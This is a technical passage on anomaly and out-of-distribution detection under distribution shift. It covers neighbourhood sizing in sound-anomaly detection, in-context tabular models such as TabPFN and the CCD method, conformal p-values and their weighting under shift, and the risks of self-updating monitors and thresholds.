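Performance usually falls once K, the number of neighbours averaged, exceeds one or two, even though averaging over more neighbours should make the estimate of local density steadier. *Mind the Gap* (Wilkinghoff, Wichern and colleagues, 2026) traced this to neighbourhoods that extend beyond a cluster. Each target recording has only nine other target recordings around it, so with K = 16 at least seven of its neighbours must come from the source. The problem can start at smaller K if the ten target recordings are scattered. For a toy car in the 2025 data, the paper reports large jumps in distance among the first few neighbours of target recordings.

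Suppose a target recording has nine neighbours from its own condition, all 0.8 away, and the nearest source recordings are 3.0 away. With K = 9, the mean neighbour distance is 0.8, so a fault 2.0 from the recording scores 2.0/0.8 = 2.5. With K = 16, the mean rises to 1.76 and the same fault scores only 1.1, barely more than a normal source input. The detector misses faults in the sparse condition because it overestimates how far apart normal recordings are there.

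The researchers' method looks for the point where each reference example's neighbourhood leaves a cluster, which they call a cluster exit, and adjusts K accordingly.

1. List the distances $d_1\le d_2\le\dots\le d_K$ from the example to its neighbours, with K as high as 64.
2. Compute the ratios $r_k=d_k/d_{k+1}$. A ratio near 1 means that the distances are growing smoothly, and a low one marks a jump. Distances of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 3.0 give ratios of 0.94, 0.94 and 0.30.
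3. Average each ratio with the next one, so that a single irregular gap has less influence.
4. Find the lowest averaged ratio and the first one below the 4th percentile of that example's own sequence. End the neighbourhood at whichever comes first.
5. Use just two neighbours if $r_1$ is below 0.85 or more than 2% above the lowest ratio.

Step 4 finds a cut even in a uniform cluster with no real boundary, because it uses the lowest ratios in each example's own list. Step 5 uses the resulting neighbourhood only if the first ratio is almost the lowest of all, so many examples probably keep two neighbours. This would help explain the small measured gain over K = 2.

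Averaged over five kinds of embedding and five datasets, the plain distance scored 0.629, LDN with two neighbours 0.659 and LDN with cluster-exit detection 0.661. The difference between the two LDN versions was 0.19 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.35). There was no average gain on the 2020 data, which has no target condition. The clearer benefit is that performance depends much less on the choice of K, staying high at 16, 32 and 64.

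Replacing full division with a partial correction, $\log D(x,y)-\alpha\log(\text{mean neighbour distance})$, was simpler and helped more. With $\alpha$ chosen to minimise the variance of the scores on the reference set, this raised LDN with two neighbours from 0.659 to 0.669. Adding cluster-exit detection then gained only 0.07 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

### Conditioning the reference on context

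Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Context*, argue that a pooled reference is the wrong standard whenever normal behaviour depends on operating conditions. If $c$ is the context, such as a machine's speed, pooling replaces the separate distributions $p(x\mid c)$ with their mixture

$$p(x)=\int p(x\mid c)\,p(c)\,dc .$$

An input can be rare in the mixture only because its context is rare, or common in the mixture but abnormal in its own context. For example, a heart rate of 150 is ordinary during exercise but alarming at rest. A pooled reference contains many readings near 150 from exercise, so a reading of 150 taken at rest lies close to them and gets a low out-of-distribution score with or without LDN.

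The researchers propose inferring the context from separate evidence, such as accelerometer readings that show whether the patient is moving, and then judging the input against $p(x\mid c)$. They reject scoring an input in every context and keeping the lowest score, because that selects the context in which the input looks most normal. LDN takes a similar minimum over the reference examples.

*Out of Context* contains no experiments, but Wilkinghoff, Imoto and Tan (2026), in *How Much Does Machine Identity Matter in Anomalous Sound Detection*, measured how much one kind of context helps. They withheld machine identity from the detector and used the lowest score over all the machines' reference sets. With BEATs embeddings, performance fell from 0.645 to 0.638 without LDN and from 0.673 to 0.654 with it. LDN without machine identity still beat the plain distance with machine identity. These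 losses are fairly small, perhaps because different machines usually sound different enough that the nearest reference comes from the right machine. A resting patient with an exercise-like heart rate is a harder case, because the reading matches the wrong context.

The usual objection to conditioning is that it requires data from every context. The researchers reply that any detector needs to have seen each normal condition, and that pooled detectors require manual threshold changes and retraining. That is a fair reply about coverage, but a separate threshold for each context also requires enough normal clips in each one. Ranking a new score among $n$ normal scores can support a false-alarm rate no lower than $1/(n+1)$. Ten clips allow a rate of about 9%, while 5% takes 19 clips and 1% takes 99. A machine with five speeds, four loads and two microphone positions has 40 contexts, so a 1% rate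 in each would take 3,960 clips.

In experiments with ten, Mkrtchian used the closest reference examples to guess whether a test clip came from the source or target condition, then converted its distance into its rank among that condition's normal scores. At thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms, this reduced the average gap between the two conditions' false-alarm rates from 31 to 16 percentage points over 15 machines, although the gap grew on the seven development machines. The actual false-alarm rate was about 21%. The guesses were right for every normal test clip of the fan but little better than chance for the bearing, slider and valve.

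On the toy car, the separate ranking lowered the source AUROC from 0.758 to 0.352. Only 6% of the anomalies scored above the highest-scoring of the ten target clips, so an anomaly assigned to the target condition often ranked below an ordinary source clip.

One compromise blends a condition's own ranking with the pooled one. Mkrtchian gives the condition's ranking a weight of $n/(n+m)$, where $n$ is its number of clips and $m$ is a chosen constant. With ten clips and $m=10$, each ranking counts for half. The best $m$ depended on the machines. Relying entirely on the conditions' own rankings raised the overall score from 0.558 to 0.593 on the 2025 evaluation machines but lowered it from 0.587 to 0.563 on the development machines.

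## When the reference is the context of an in-context model

An ordinary detector keeps its reference set separate from the classifier it monitors, so replacing the reference set changes the alarms but not the predictions. An in-context model, by contrast, takes a labelled table, called the context, every time it makes a prediction, and needs no retraining for a new task. The context is both its training data and its reference set, so changing it changes the predictions as well as the anomaly scores.

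The best-known in-context model for tables is TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network, which means that it was trained on artificial tables. During training, a program repeatedly draws a random rule for generating data, uses it to produce a table, and hides some of the labels. The network learns to predict the hidden labels from the other rows. After millions of such tables, its predictions approximate an average over the possible rules, weighted by how well each rule fits the context.

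Given a real table, the network computes a weight for each context row and combines the rows using those weights, a step called attention. The first TabPFN handled 1,000 context rows, and the latest handles a million. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) explains that this version computes class probabilities by attention over the context's labels, which amounts to a weighted vote.

*Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) proves that a prior-data fitted network's systematic error can vanish on a rich range of problems only if, as the context grows, its predictions come to depend only on context rows close to the test row. A good in-context model with a large context therefore resembles a nearest-neighbour method with learned weights, and it has trouble with test rows that have no close neighbours.

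### Confidence as familiarity

The largest class probability is the model's confidence, and many detectors treat low confidence as a sign of an anomaly. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, argue that an in-context model's confidence mostly measures how close a row is to the context. They analyse a simplified model in which the probability of class $y$ is

$$p(y\mid x;C)=\frac{\alpha\,\pi_y+\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}\beta(\lVert x-x_i\rVert)}{\alpha+\sum_{i}\beta(\lVert x-x_i\rVert)} .$$

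Here $\pi_y$ is the probability of the class before any data (the prior), $\alpha$ sets how much the prior counts, and $\beta$ is a weight of at most 1 that shrinks toward zero with distance.

Suppose there are four equally likely classes and $\alpha=1$. If the context rows near a test row all have the same label and their weights add up to 9, the confidence is $(0.25+9)/(1+9)$, or 0.925. The confidence falls to 0.625 when the total weight is 1, to 0.32 when it is 0.1, and to the prior of 0.25 when it is 0.

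The "confidence as familiarity" proposition generalises this. If the closest of $n$ context rows is a distance $\delta$ away and $c_0$ is the largest prior probability, the confidence is at most

$$c_0+(1-c_0)\,\frac{n\,\beta(\delta)}{\alpha+n\,\beta(\delta)} ,$$

which falls to $c_0$ as $\delta$ grows. The true class of the row doesn't appear in this limit. If a normal row and a row of an unknown class are both far from the context, both have a confidence near the prior, and the detector can't tell them apart.

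The limit is loose for large contexts, because $n$ multiplies the weight. If the closest row has a weight of 0.01, the confidence in the example is at most 0.32 with 10 context rows but could reach 0.93 with 1,000.

The proposition holds for real models only on some tables. On cardiotocography, the fetal heart recordings that Huang and colleagues also used, TabPFN's confidence in correctly classified rows fell more steeply with distance from the context than that of decision trees or a conventionally trained network. Wu and colleagues saw the same on two other tables. On three more (consumer, covertype and dementia), rows far from the context received higher confidence than rows near it.

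One possible reason for the reversal is that attention weights always add up to 1, so the network has no built-in counterpart to $\alpha$. Suppose the nearest row of one class is 5 units away, the nearest row of another is 6, and the weights are $e^{-\delta^2}$. With two equally likely classes and $\alpha=1$, the formula gives a confidence of almost exactly 0.5. Without the prior, the closer row gets more than 99.99% of the weight, even though both rows are far away.

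### New entities and unknown classes

Wu and colleagues apply this to tables whose rows come from separate entities, such as people, sellers or periods of time. For example, an online marketplace might use an in-context model to sort listings into product categories. The model should accept a new seller's listing in a known category (covariate shift) and reject a listing from a category absent from the context (semantic shift), but both may look unfamiliar.

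To measure this, they built NEO-Tab, a benchmark of 14 tables. In each table, they chose the smallest class with at least 30 rows as the unknown class and kept it out of the context. All the test rows, normal and unknown, came from entities that were absent from the context. They compared 17 detectors, mostly using TabPFN v2, an older version. The detectors included distances, scores based on TabPFN's output, classical outlier methods, pretrained outlier detectors and two versions of their own method.

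On a table of gesture recordings, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 on known classes from familiar entities, 0.51 on known classes from new entities and 0.76 on the unknown class. A detector that flags low confidence would therefore tend to reject normal rows from new entities before the anomalies. The proposition explains why confidence drops for new entities, but not why it stayed higher on the unknown class.

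Another test changed only the normal test rows, from familiar entities to new ones, and kept the context and the unknown-class rows fixed. Thirteen of 14 detectors gave the new entities higher anomaly scores. AUROC fell by 7.3 points for kNN, 10.0 for LOF, and 15.7 and 20.3 for two scores computed from TabPFN's embeddings, although embeddings often improve detection in other settings.

In-context models also seem more sensitive to new entities than conventionally trained ones. When the normal rows came from new entities, the AUROC of the confidence score fell by 8.5 to 9.2 points with three in-context models. It fell by 5.1 points with CatBoost, which uses decision trees, and by 2.1 with TabM, a neural network trained on each table.

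Distance and confidence often fail on different tables. Confidence had an AUROC below 0.24 on four tables. On three of them, kNN on the raw features reached 0.84 to 0.87. Distance avoids the model's overconfidence about unknown classes, but it flags a new seller as an outlier.

### Why random splits hide the problem

Researchers usually test a detector by splitting a table's rows at random, which places rows from the same person or seller in both the context and the test set. Whether this is appropriate depends on the application. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduced the benchmark behind six of the NEO-Tab tables, contrasts an investigator looking for fraud among past transactions with a bank screening new ones. A random split suits the investigator, but the bank should test on transactions made after those in the training data.

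The measured AUROC is an average over the two kinds of normal row, weighted by their shares of the normal rows in the test set. If a detector scores 0.85 with familiar entities and 0.70 with new ones, and 5% of the normal rows come from new entities, the measured AUROC is about 0.84, which barely reflects the lower score on new entities.

On the six tables from *Beyond IID*, taking the normal test rows from familiar entities instead of new ones raised the AUROC of all eight detectors by 5.2 to 15.8 points. It also changed their ranking. Over all 14 tables, Mahalanobis distance on TabPFN's embeddings beat kNN on the raw features in a random split (0.856 against 0.786), but was slightly behind on new entities (0.736 against 0.742). An operator who chose between these two by the random split would have picked the detector whose AUROC falls more in deployment.

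Some evaluations also replace each score with its rank within the test batch. If every row in the batch comes from a new entity, ranking removes the overall rise in scores, so the detector appears unaffected by new entities, however far they are from the context. A deployed detector with a fixed threshold would still flag them.

New groups also lower the accuracy of the predictions. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine in-context models on three tables and found AUROC losses of up to 0.060 under shift. *When to Trust a PFN* develops an alarm for such losses in accuracy, which is a different task from detecting unknown classes. The losses on new groups may be shrinking. Prior Labs added artificial tables to its training data in which the test rows come from a new group, and TabPFN-3.5 now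 matches the best conventional models on grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows. Its confidence may also be more reliable on new entities than TabPFN v2's was.

### Holding groups out of the context

For an in-context model, a new entity is one that is missing from the context. The operator can therefore make an existing entity new by removing it from the context, without retraining the model. Wu and colleagues propose Context-Calibrated Detection (CCD), which removes entities in this way to learn what scores to expect for normal rows from new entities.

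1. Divide the context into at most five parts, keeping all the rows of an entity together. Remove one part, score its rows against the remaining context, and repeat for each part. These group-out scores show what to expect from new entities.
2. Repeat this with five random parts, so that most removed rows still have rows from their own entity in the context. These scores show what to expect from familiar entities.
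3. For each test row, compute TabPFN's confidence and three distances: the mean distance to the 10 nearest context rows in the raw features, the same distance using only the directions that separate the known classes, and the Mahalanobis distance in TabPFN's embedding.
4. Find where each of these four values ranks among its group-out scores, and convert the rank to a position on the standard normal curve. A distance at the 84th percentile becomes about 1, and one at the 98th becomes about 2. Low confidence gives a high value.
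5. Average the three converted distances, giving less weight to those that react strongly to new entities, and rescale the result to a standard deviation of 1. If $S$ is the probability that a group-out score exceeds a random-out score from step 2, the weight is proportional to $1-2\,|S-\tfrac12|$.
6. Add the confidence, weighted by $a$, the share of rows in step 1 that kept a confidence above 0.9. With $v$ for the combined distance and $u$ for the converted confidence, the final score is $(v+a\,u)/(1+a)$.

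Suppose listings from familiar sellers usually lie 1 to 2 units from the context, while listings from held-out sellers lie 3 to 5 units away. A new seller's listing at a distance of 4 is unusually far compared with familiar sellers' listings but typical of held-out sellers' listings. A listing at a distance of 7 is unusually far compared with both groups.

In step 5, a distance with $S=0.5$, which doesn't distinguish new entities from familiar ones, gets full weight. A distance with $S=0.75$ gets half weight, and one with $S=1$ gets none. In step 6, $a$ is at most 1, so confidence never gets more weight than the distances. For example, if $v=1.5$, $u=-0.5$ and $a=0.4$, the final score is 0.93.

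Converting a single distance to a rank preserves the order of the test rows, so step 4 cannot improve that distance's AUROC. The conversion makes the threshold suitable for new entities and puts the four scores on a common scale. Only combining the scores can improve the ranking. Every value beyond the most extreme group-out score gets the same rank, so with 1,000 context rows, no converted score can exceed about 3.3.

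### How well it works

| Detector | AUROC, random split | AUROC, new entities |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN's confidence | 0.676 | 0.566 |
| LOF | 0.740 | 0.665 |
| kNN on embeddings | 0.838 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis distance on embeddings | 0.856 | 0.736 |
| kNN on features | 0.786 | 0.742 |
| kNN on features, k tuned | 0.752 | 0.744 |
| CCD | 0.865 | 0.818 |

The tuned kNN uses the k that makes it least sensitive to new entities, again judged by removing groups from the context. CCD beat it on 12 of the 14 tables and by 7.4 points on average. Its lead was similar with two other in-context models, TabICLv2 and TabDPT. After correction for multiple comparisons, CCD's advantage was statistically significant against 14 of the 16 other detectors. The exceptions were Mahalanobis distance on embeddings and an unsupervised use of TabPFN, which averaged 0.749.

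CCD is still far from reliable. At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal rows, it missed half of the unknown-class rows. It was the best detector on only four tables, and on its worst table its AUROC was 0.488, slightly below chance. But on the four tables where confidence failed most severely, its AUROCs were between 0.774 and 0.874. Its performance also depends heavily on which class is unknown. When the researchers withheld the second-smallest class instead of the smallest, its average AUROC fell to 0.689, compared with 0.641 for the tuned kNN.

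Removing the confidence from CCD lowered its score by 3.3 points, removing the distance along class-separating directions lowered it by 2.4, and removing the embedding distance lowered it by 1.4. Removing the raw-feature distance made no difference. Weighting the three distances equally lowered the score by only 0.7 points, so the weighting in step 5 matters less than having different kinds of evidence. No ablation calibrated the full combination against familiar entities, so the ablations don't show how much of the gain comes from holding groups out.

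Measuring distance along class-separating directions helps because it ignores columns that vary between entities but don't distinguish the known classes, such as a seller's location. For the same reason, it can't detect an unknown class that differs from the known classes only in those columns.

### When held-out groups resemble future ones

The group-out scores are a fair guide to new entities only if the groups are exchangeable, meaning that past and future groups are independent draws from the same population. This assumption fails when a marketplace that has always attracted sellers from one country opens in another. Removing one old seller from the context shows how much the old sellers differ from one another, which may be far less than they differ from the new ones.

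The assumption is harder to meet for temporal data. CCD divides a temporal table into five blocks and treats each as a group. When it holds out the third block, the context still contains the periods just before and after it, but for a future period the context contains only earlier periods. If the data drift steadily, future data will lie farther from the context than most of the held-out blocks did.

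The number of entities also limits the precision of the estimate. A context with 1,000 rows from five people contains only five examples of what a new person looks like. Removing a fifth of the context also introduces a small bias, because it lengthens the neighbour distances slightly.

On their development data, Wu and colleagues compared the sensitivity to new entities that CCD estimated from the context with the sensitivity they measured on actual test entities. Across tables, the two had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.92. This supports the method on tables where the test groups resemble the context groups, but it provides little evidence about how the method would perform on a new population.

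### Detectors pretrained to find outliers

Other researchers have trained in-context models to detect outliers directly. Shen, Wen and Akoglu (2024) introduced the first such model for tables, *FoMo-0D*. Its context contains only normal rows, without class labels, and it outputs the probability that a test row is an outlier. They trained it on artificial tables in which normal rows form up to five Gaussian clusters and outliers come from wider versions of the same clusters. They liken its attention to a kNN detector that has learned which rows to compare, so the user doesn't have to choose k.

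FoMo-0D did well on ADBench, a collection of 57 real datasets. kNN with k = 5 had a better average rank, 9.0 against 11.9, but the difference was not statistically significant. FoMo-0D needs no preparation for a new table, but it was slower than kNN, taking 7.7 milliseconds per test row on the largest dataset against 0.17.

Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *From Zero to Hero*, improved on it with OutFormer. They added artificial tables with cause-and-effect relations and with skewed features, and used a training schedule that favours the tables from which the network is currently learning most. Without the schedule, adding the new tables made the detector worse. OutFormer takes up to 5,000 context rows and averages its scores over 50 random selections of rows and columns. On ADBench it had the best average rank of 12 detectors, at 4.0 against 5.1 for kNN. Over more than 1,500 datasets,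 its lead over kNN in average rank shrank to 5.1 against 5.4. The difference in AUROC between OutFormer and kNN was not statistically significant in either comparison.

On the new entities in NEO-Tab, FoMo-0D averaged 0.676 and OutFormer 0.682, both below plain kNN at 0.742. New entities explain only part of this gap, since both models also trailed kNN in the random split, at 0.710 and 0.748 against 0.786. But their training probably makes them sensitive to new entities. The normal test rows in their artificial tables come from the same distribution as the context, so the networks learn to treat unfamiliar rows as outliers. Training them on tables with new groups, as Prior Labs did for TabPFN-3.5, might reduce this sensitivity.

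### How much context to supply

CCD keeps its advantage over the tuned kNN when the context is small. When Wu and colleagues limited the context to 500 or 1,000 rows, CCD led by 8.3 points, slightly more than with the full context. The larger lead doesn't show that either detector works better with fewer rows.

For time series, the context is usually a stretch of the series itself. Lan, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection*, trained a detector called TimeRCD on artificial series to judge each point against the surrounding window. Both a spike among square waves and a square wave among spikes count as anomalies, so the network can't succeed by memorising which shapes are normal. The window has no labels and may contain anomalies.

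The default window is 5,000 time steps, but Lan and colleagues also tried lengths from 1,000 to 15,000. The table gives F1 scores for six of their datasets.

| Dataset | Number of series | Average length | 1,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 15,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCR | 228 | 67,819 | 0.246 | 0.335 | 0.369 |
| Power | 1 | 35,040 | 0.207 | 0.231 | 0.365 |
| YAHOO | 259 | 1,560 | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
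| NEK | 9 | 1,073 | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| WSD | 111 | 17,445 | 0.431 | 0.410 | 0.368 |
| SED | 3 | 23,332 | 0.427 | 0.609 | 0.499 |

Longer windows help when normal behaviour follows a long cycle that a short window would cut off. They make little difference on YAHOO and NEK because most of those series are too short to fill them. On WSD, F1 peaked at 0.457 with a 3,000-step window and declined with longer ones. Lan and colleagues suggest shorter windows when anomalies are very local or the series has little periodic structure. A long window can also include older operating conditions, so an anomaly that stands out from the past hour may resemble something that was normal last week. The results for UCR and WSD deserve the most weight because those datasets contain many series, while Power has one and SED has three.

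## Setting the alarm threshold when the reference no longer matches

Operators usually want an alarm with a stated false-alarm rate, such as 5%. A conformal p-value provides one without assuming anything about the shape of the data. It uses the same held-out normal examples as the standard quantile threshold, here called calibration examples, with scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$. A new input $x$ with score $s$ then gets the p-value

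$$u(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s_i\ge s\}}{n+1},$$

and the detector flags it if $u(x)$ is at most the chosen rate $\alpha$. With 99 calibration examples, three of which score at least as high as the new input, the p-value is 4/100, so a detector set to 5% raises an alarm.

The proof assumes that the new input is normal and that the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. Its p-value is at most $\alpha$ only if it takes one of the top $\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$ places, which has probability at most $\alpha$. Ties only make the p-value larger, so the bound still holds. This guarantee covers only false alarms, so it holds even for a score that is useless for detecting anomalies.

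The stated false-alarm rate is also an average over the calibration sets an operator might have collected. With 19 examples and a 5% rate, the detector flags any input that scores higher than all of them. For $0.9^{19}$, or 13.5%, of such calibration sets, it will flag more than a tenth of normal inputs. With 1,000 examples, the actual rate is typically within about one percentage point of 5%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) offers a correction for "unlucky" calibration sets, which enlarges the p-values so that they are valid for a chosen share of sets, such as 90%.

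### Flagging many inputs at once

Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low, so an operator may prefer to limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of alarms that are false. For a batch of $m$ inputs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$, then flags the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that this keeps the FDR at or below $\alpha$ with conformal p-values, even though all of them depend on the same calibration examples.

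Other procedures are not valid under that dependence. Fisher's method, for example, combines the p-values of a batch into a single alarm. At a nominal rate of 5%, its actual false-alarm rate approaches 20.5% when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set.

A small calibration set also limits what the procedure can find, because no p-value can fall below $1/(n+1)$. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, give an example with 1,000 calibration examples, a batch of 1,000 and an FDR of 10%, where the procedure must flag at least ten inputs or none. Even a perfect score finds only 3.1% of the anomalies on average when the batch contains five, but it finds all of them when the batch contains ten. For the earlier example of 10,000 normal inputs and 10 anomalies a day, a perfect score would need 10,009 calibration examples to be sure of finding every anomaly.

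The correction for unlucky calibration sets makes small p-values even harder to reach. Hennhöfer and Preisach tested the correction with three detectors on eight tabular datasets, using 2,000 calibration examples. The median share of anomalies found fell from 10.3% to 0.7%.

### Where a shift breaks the proof, and how weights mend it

The proof assumes that the new input's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of calibration scores, which fails when the calibration examples come from the source density $q$ and the new input comes from the target density $p$. Suppose source readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is the distance from 0, so the 5% threshold is 1.96. If in-distribution readings then shift up by 2, 52% of their scores exceed that threshold. Collecting more source examples doesn't correct this, because it only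 makes the estimate of the source threshold more precise.

The repair gives each calibration example a weight $w(x)=p(x)/q(x)$, so that examples typical of the target count for more. The weighted p-value is

$$u_w(x)=\frac{w(x)+\sum_{i:\,s_i\ge s}w(x_i)}{w(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)} .$$

To see why this works, suppose we know the values of the $n+1$ inputs but not their order. The probability that $x_j$ is the new input is proportional to $p(x_j)$ times the product of $q$ over all the others, which equals $w(x_j)$ times the product of $q$ over all $n+1$ inputs. That last product is the same for every $j$, so the probability is $w(x_j)$ divided by the sum of the weights, instead of $1/(n+1)$, and the rest of the proof still holds. In *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026), the unweighted p-values for data with no signal cluster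 at small values, and weighting with the true ratio makes them uniform again.

Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, apply these p-values to outlier detection. In their example, a bank included extra transactions by women in its set of normal transactions to balance the sexes. The bank knows the weights exactly because it chose the sampling rule.

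Weighting can destroy the kind of dependence that lets the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure control the false discovery rate (FDR), so Jin and Candès designed a replacement that controls it when the weights are correct. In their test on bank-marketing records, the two procedures differed on at most five of about 3,700 decisions. *Almost Controlled* (2026) studies how far the ordinary procedure's FDR can deviate from its target.

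### What the weights cost

For the readings that moved up by 2, the weight is $e^{2x-2}$. A calibration reading of 3 has a weight of 55 and a reading of 0 has a weight of 0.14, so one counts as much as 400 of the other. Only one or two of 1,000 source readings exceed 3, but 16% of target readings do, so one or two examples have to represent a sixth of the target. The effective sample size measures this concentration:

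$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\;\approx\; n\,e^{-\delta^2}$$

for a unit normal distribution moved by $\delta$. With $\delta=2$, 1,000 calibration examples count as about 18. With $\delta=1$ they count as 368. Shifts in several directions add up, so a shift of 0.5 in each of ten independent directions leaves about 82, and the same shift in each of 50 leaves less than one.

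The effective sample size computed from an actual sample can be too high because the sample usually lacks the examples that would have the largest weights. In one simulation by Hennhöfer and Preisach, with a shift of about 3.3 and 500 calibration examples, the median computed value was about 7, while the formula gives 0.01.

A new input's own weight also sets a minimum for its p-value. A reading of 4 has a weight of about 400, while the 1,000 calibration weights add up to about 1,000, so its p-value is at least 0.29 however high its score. At a 5% false-alarm rate, no reading above about 3 can set off an alarm, even if a fault caused it. This problem is milder when the weights depend on something the fault doesn't change. For example, if the weights correct for room temperature and the score measures vibration, a faulty machine has the same weight as a healthy one in the same room.

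Weighting can't help where the source density is zero, because the ratio of target to source density is infinite there. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes software for these methods, restricts them to distributions that overlap. Even a large overlap can be insufficient. In an example from Hennhöfer and Preisach, the two distributions share 95% of their mass, but the weights are undefined because the source lacks a region that holds 5% of normal target data. If the source has a hundredth of the target's share in that region, or 0.05% of its data, the weights exist, but 500 calibration examples have a 78% chance of including none from the region.

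### When the ratio is an estimate

Operators rarely know the ratio, so they usually train a classifier to tell source examples from target examples and convert its predicted odds into weights. These estimated weights describe a distribution $\hat p$ instead of $p$. A threshold of $\alpha$ therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ plus the total variation distance between $\hat p$ and $p$, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event.

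Hennhöfer and Preisach compared two classifiers on their eight datasets, using 250 normal examples from each side of the shift to fit the weights. They tested two shifts, one that depended on a single feature direction and one that depended on an interaction between two directions. The table gives medians over 24 combinations of dataset and detector, with a target false discovery rate (FDR) of 10%.

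| Weights | FDR, single direction | Anomalies found | FDR, interaction | Anomalies found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 30.8% | 11.7% | 12.8% |
| True ratio | 5.1% | 10.8% | 5.4% | 11.8% |
| Logistic regression | 5.7% | 11.0% | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| Random forest | 6.8% | 11.7% | 5.9% | 11.4% |

Logistic regression suits a shift along a single direction, where its total variation error was 0.066. Its error was 0.541 on the interaction shift because it can't represent the interaction. At a 5% threshold, the false-alarm rate could therefore reach 12% for the single-direction shift and 59% for the interaction shift. On the interaction shift, the average FDR exceeded the target in 12 of the 24 combinations, and more fitting data didn't reduce the error. The effective sample size, the usual diagnostic, was also misleading because it appeared 20 times larger than it really was.

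Capping large weights is a common remedy for instability. With logistic regression and the single-direction shift, a cap of 3 raised the share of anomalies found from 11.0% to 20.4%, but also raised the FDR from 5.7% to 10.0%. The capped weights correspond to a different target distribution, so the original guarantee no longer applies.

These weights came from normal target examples, but an operator who has 250 of those can rank new scores among them without needing a ratio. Weighting makes more sense when the operator knows the sampling rule, or when the shift involves a variable that is easy to record in quantity, such as temperature.

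### The old threshold or verified target examples

Keeping the old threshold assumes that the distribution of scores for normal inputs stays the same, even if the inputs change. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) checked this assumption in 96 settings with image, text and document embeddings. Thresholds set on training data for a 10% false alarm rate gave 19.4% on normal test data. Shifting the old calibration data to the new mean didn't help, because the spread had changed.

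The error can be far larger in industrial control systems. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied five detectors that monitor these systems. On recordings from SWaT, a water-treatment test plant, four of the detectors flagged 78% to 80% of normal moments, although their thresholds were meant to flag 1%. The fifth flagged 1.3%, so how much a change in the plant raises the false alarm rate can depend on the detector.

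Recalibrating on verified target examples makes the proof apply again, provided that the examples are normal and that future normal inputs resemble them. Twenty recordings from one quiet morning may all be normal but differ from later normal recordings. Target examples are also more useful than source examples. In a simulation by Hennhöfer and Preisach with a shift of 1.35 standard deviations, a detector calibrated on perfectly weighted source examples found 23% of the anomalies with 1,000 examples and 45% with 5,000. With 1,000 target examples, it found 56%.

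Changing the threshold doesn't change how the detector ranks inputs. In the earlier example where the shift reversed the order of normal inputs and anomalies, restoring a 5% false-alarm rate would leave almost every anomaly undetected. The operator would also have to replace the reference, using some target examples for the new reference and others for calibration. The same examples can't simply be used for both, because a stored example is at distance zero from itself.

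### Refreshing from unlabelled data

Many monitors update themselves to avoid the cost of checking examples. One common design adjusts the threshold $\tau$ after every input. Let $a_t$ be 1 if input $t$ sets off an alarm and 0 otherwise, and let $\eta$ be a step size:

$$\tau_{t+1}=\tau_t+\eta\,(a_t-\alpha),\qquad \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t=\alpha+\frac{\tau_{T+1}-\tau_1}{\eta T}.$$

The equation on the right follows from adding up the updates. If the threshold stays within fixed limits, the alarm rate approaches $\alpha$ for any data, including data from a failing machine. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) points out that such a monitor adapts to a slow fault as readily as to harmless drift. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, a fault that raises the scores by 0.001 per input increases the alarm rate only to about 6%, because the threshold rises with the scores.

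Refreshing the reference set carries the same danger. If a kNN detector with k = 10 adds one recording a minute to its reference set without checks, it would start to accept a sudden fault after about ten minutes. Once a rolling reference contains only faulty recordings, the repaired machine may set off the alarm.

Shi and colleagues tested a refresh policy on 15 pairs of detectors and datasets from three test plants. They measured the Mahalanobis distance of each detector's prediction errors from a normal reference. They refitted that reference every hour on a 12-hour window that ended an hour earlier, but paused the refits while alarms were frequent.

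The mean AUROC was 0.751 without refreshing and 0.759 with refreshing everywhere, but individual results changed much more, in both directions. One detector's AUROC rose from 0.450 to 0.785 on the WADI data, while another's fell from 0.887 to 0.518 on SWaT. Refreshing only where scores had risen persistently gave a mean of 0.809. The rule is to take the median score in each hour, then the median of those hourly medians, and refresh if the result is more than ten times the score expected when the reference matches. Refreshing would have lowered the AUROC in all eight pairs that the rule excluded, and it raised the AUROC in four of the seven pairs that the rule selected.

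The rule needs the whole recording, so a live monitor couldn't have applied it in this form. A long attack also raises the scores, which can trigger a refresh that treats the attack as normal. The pause during frequent alarms didn't always prevent this. In another test, on short batch processes, refreshing improved the results for only 5 of the 17 recordings selected for it.

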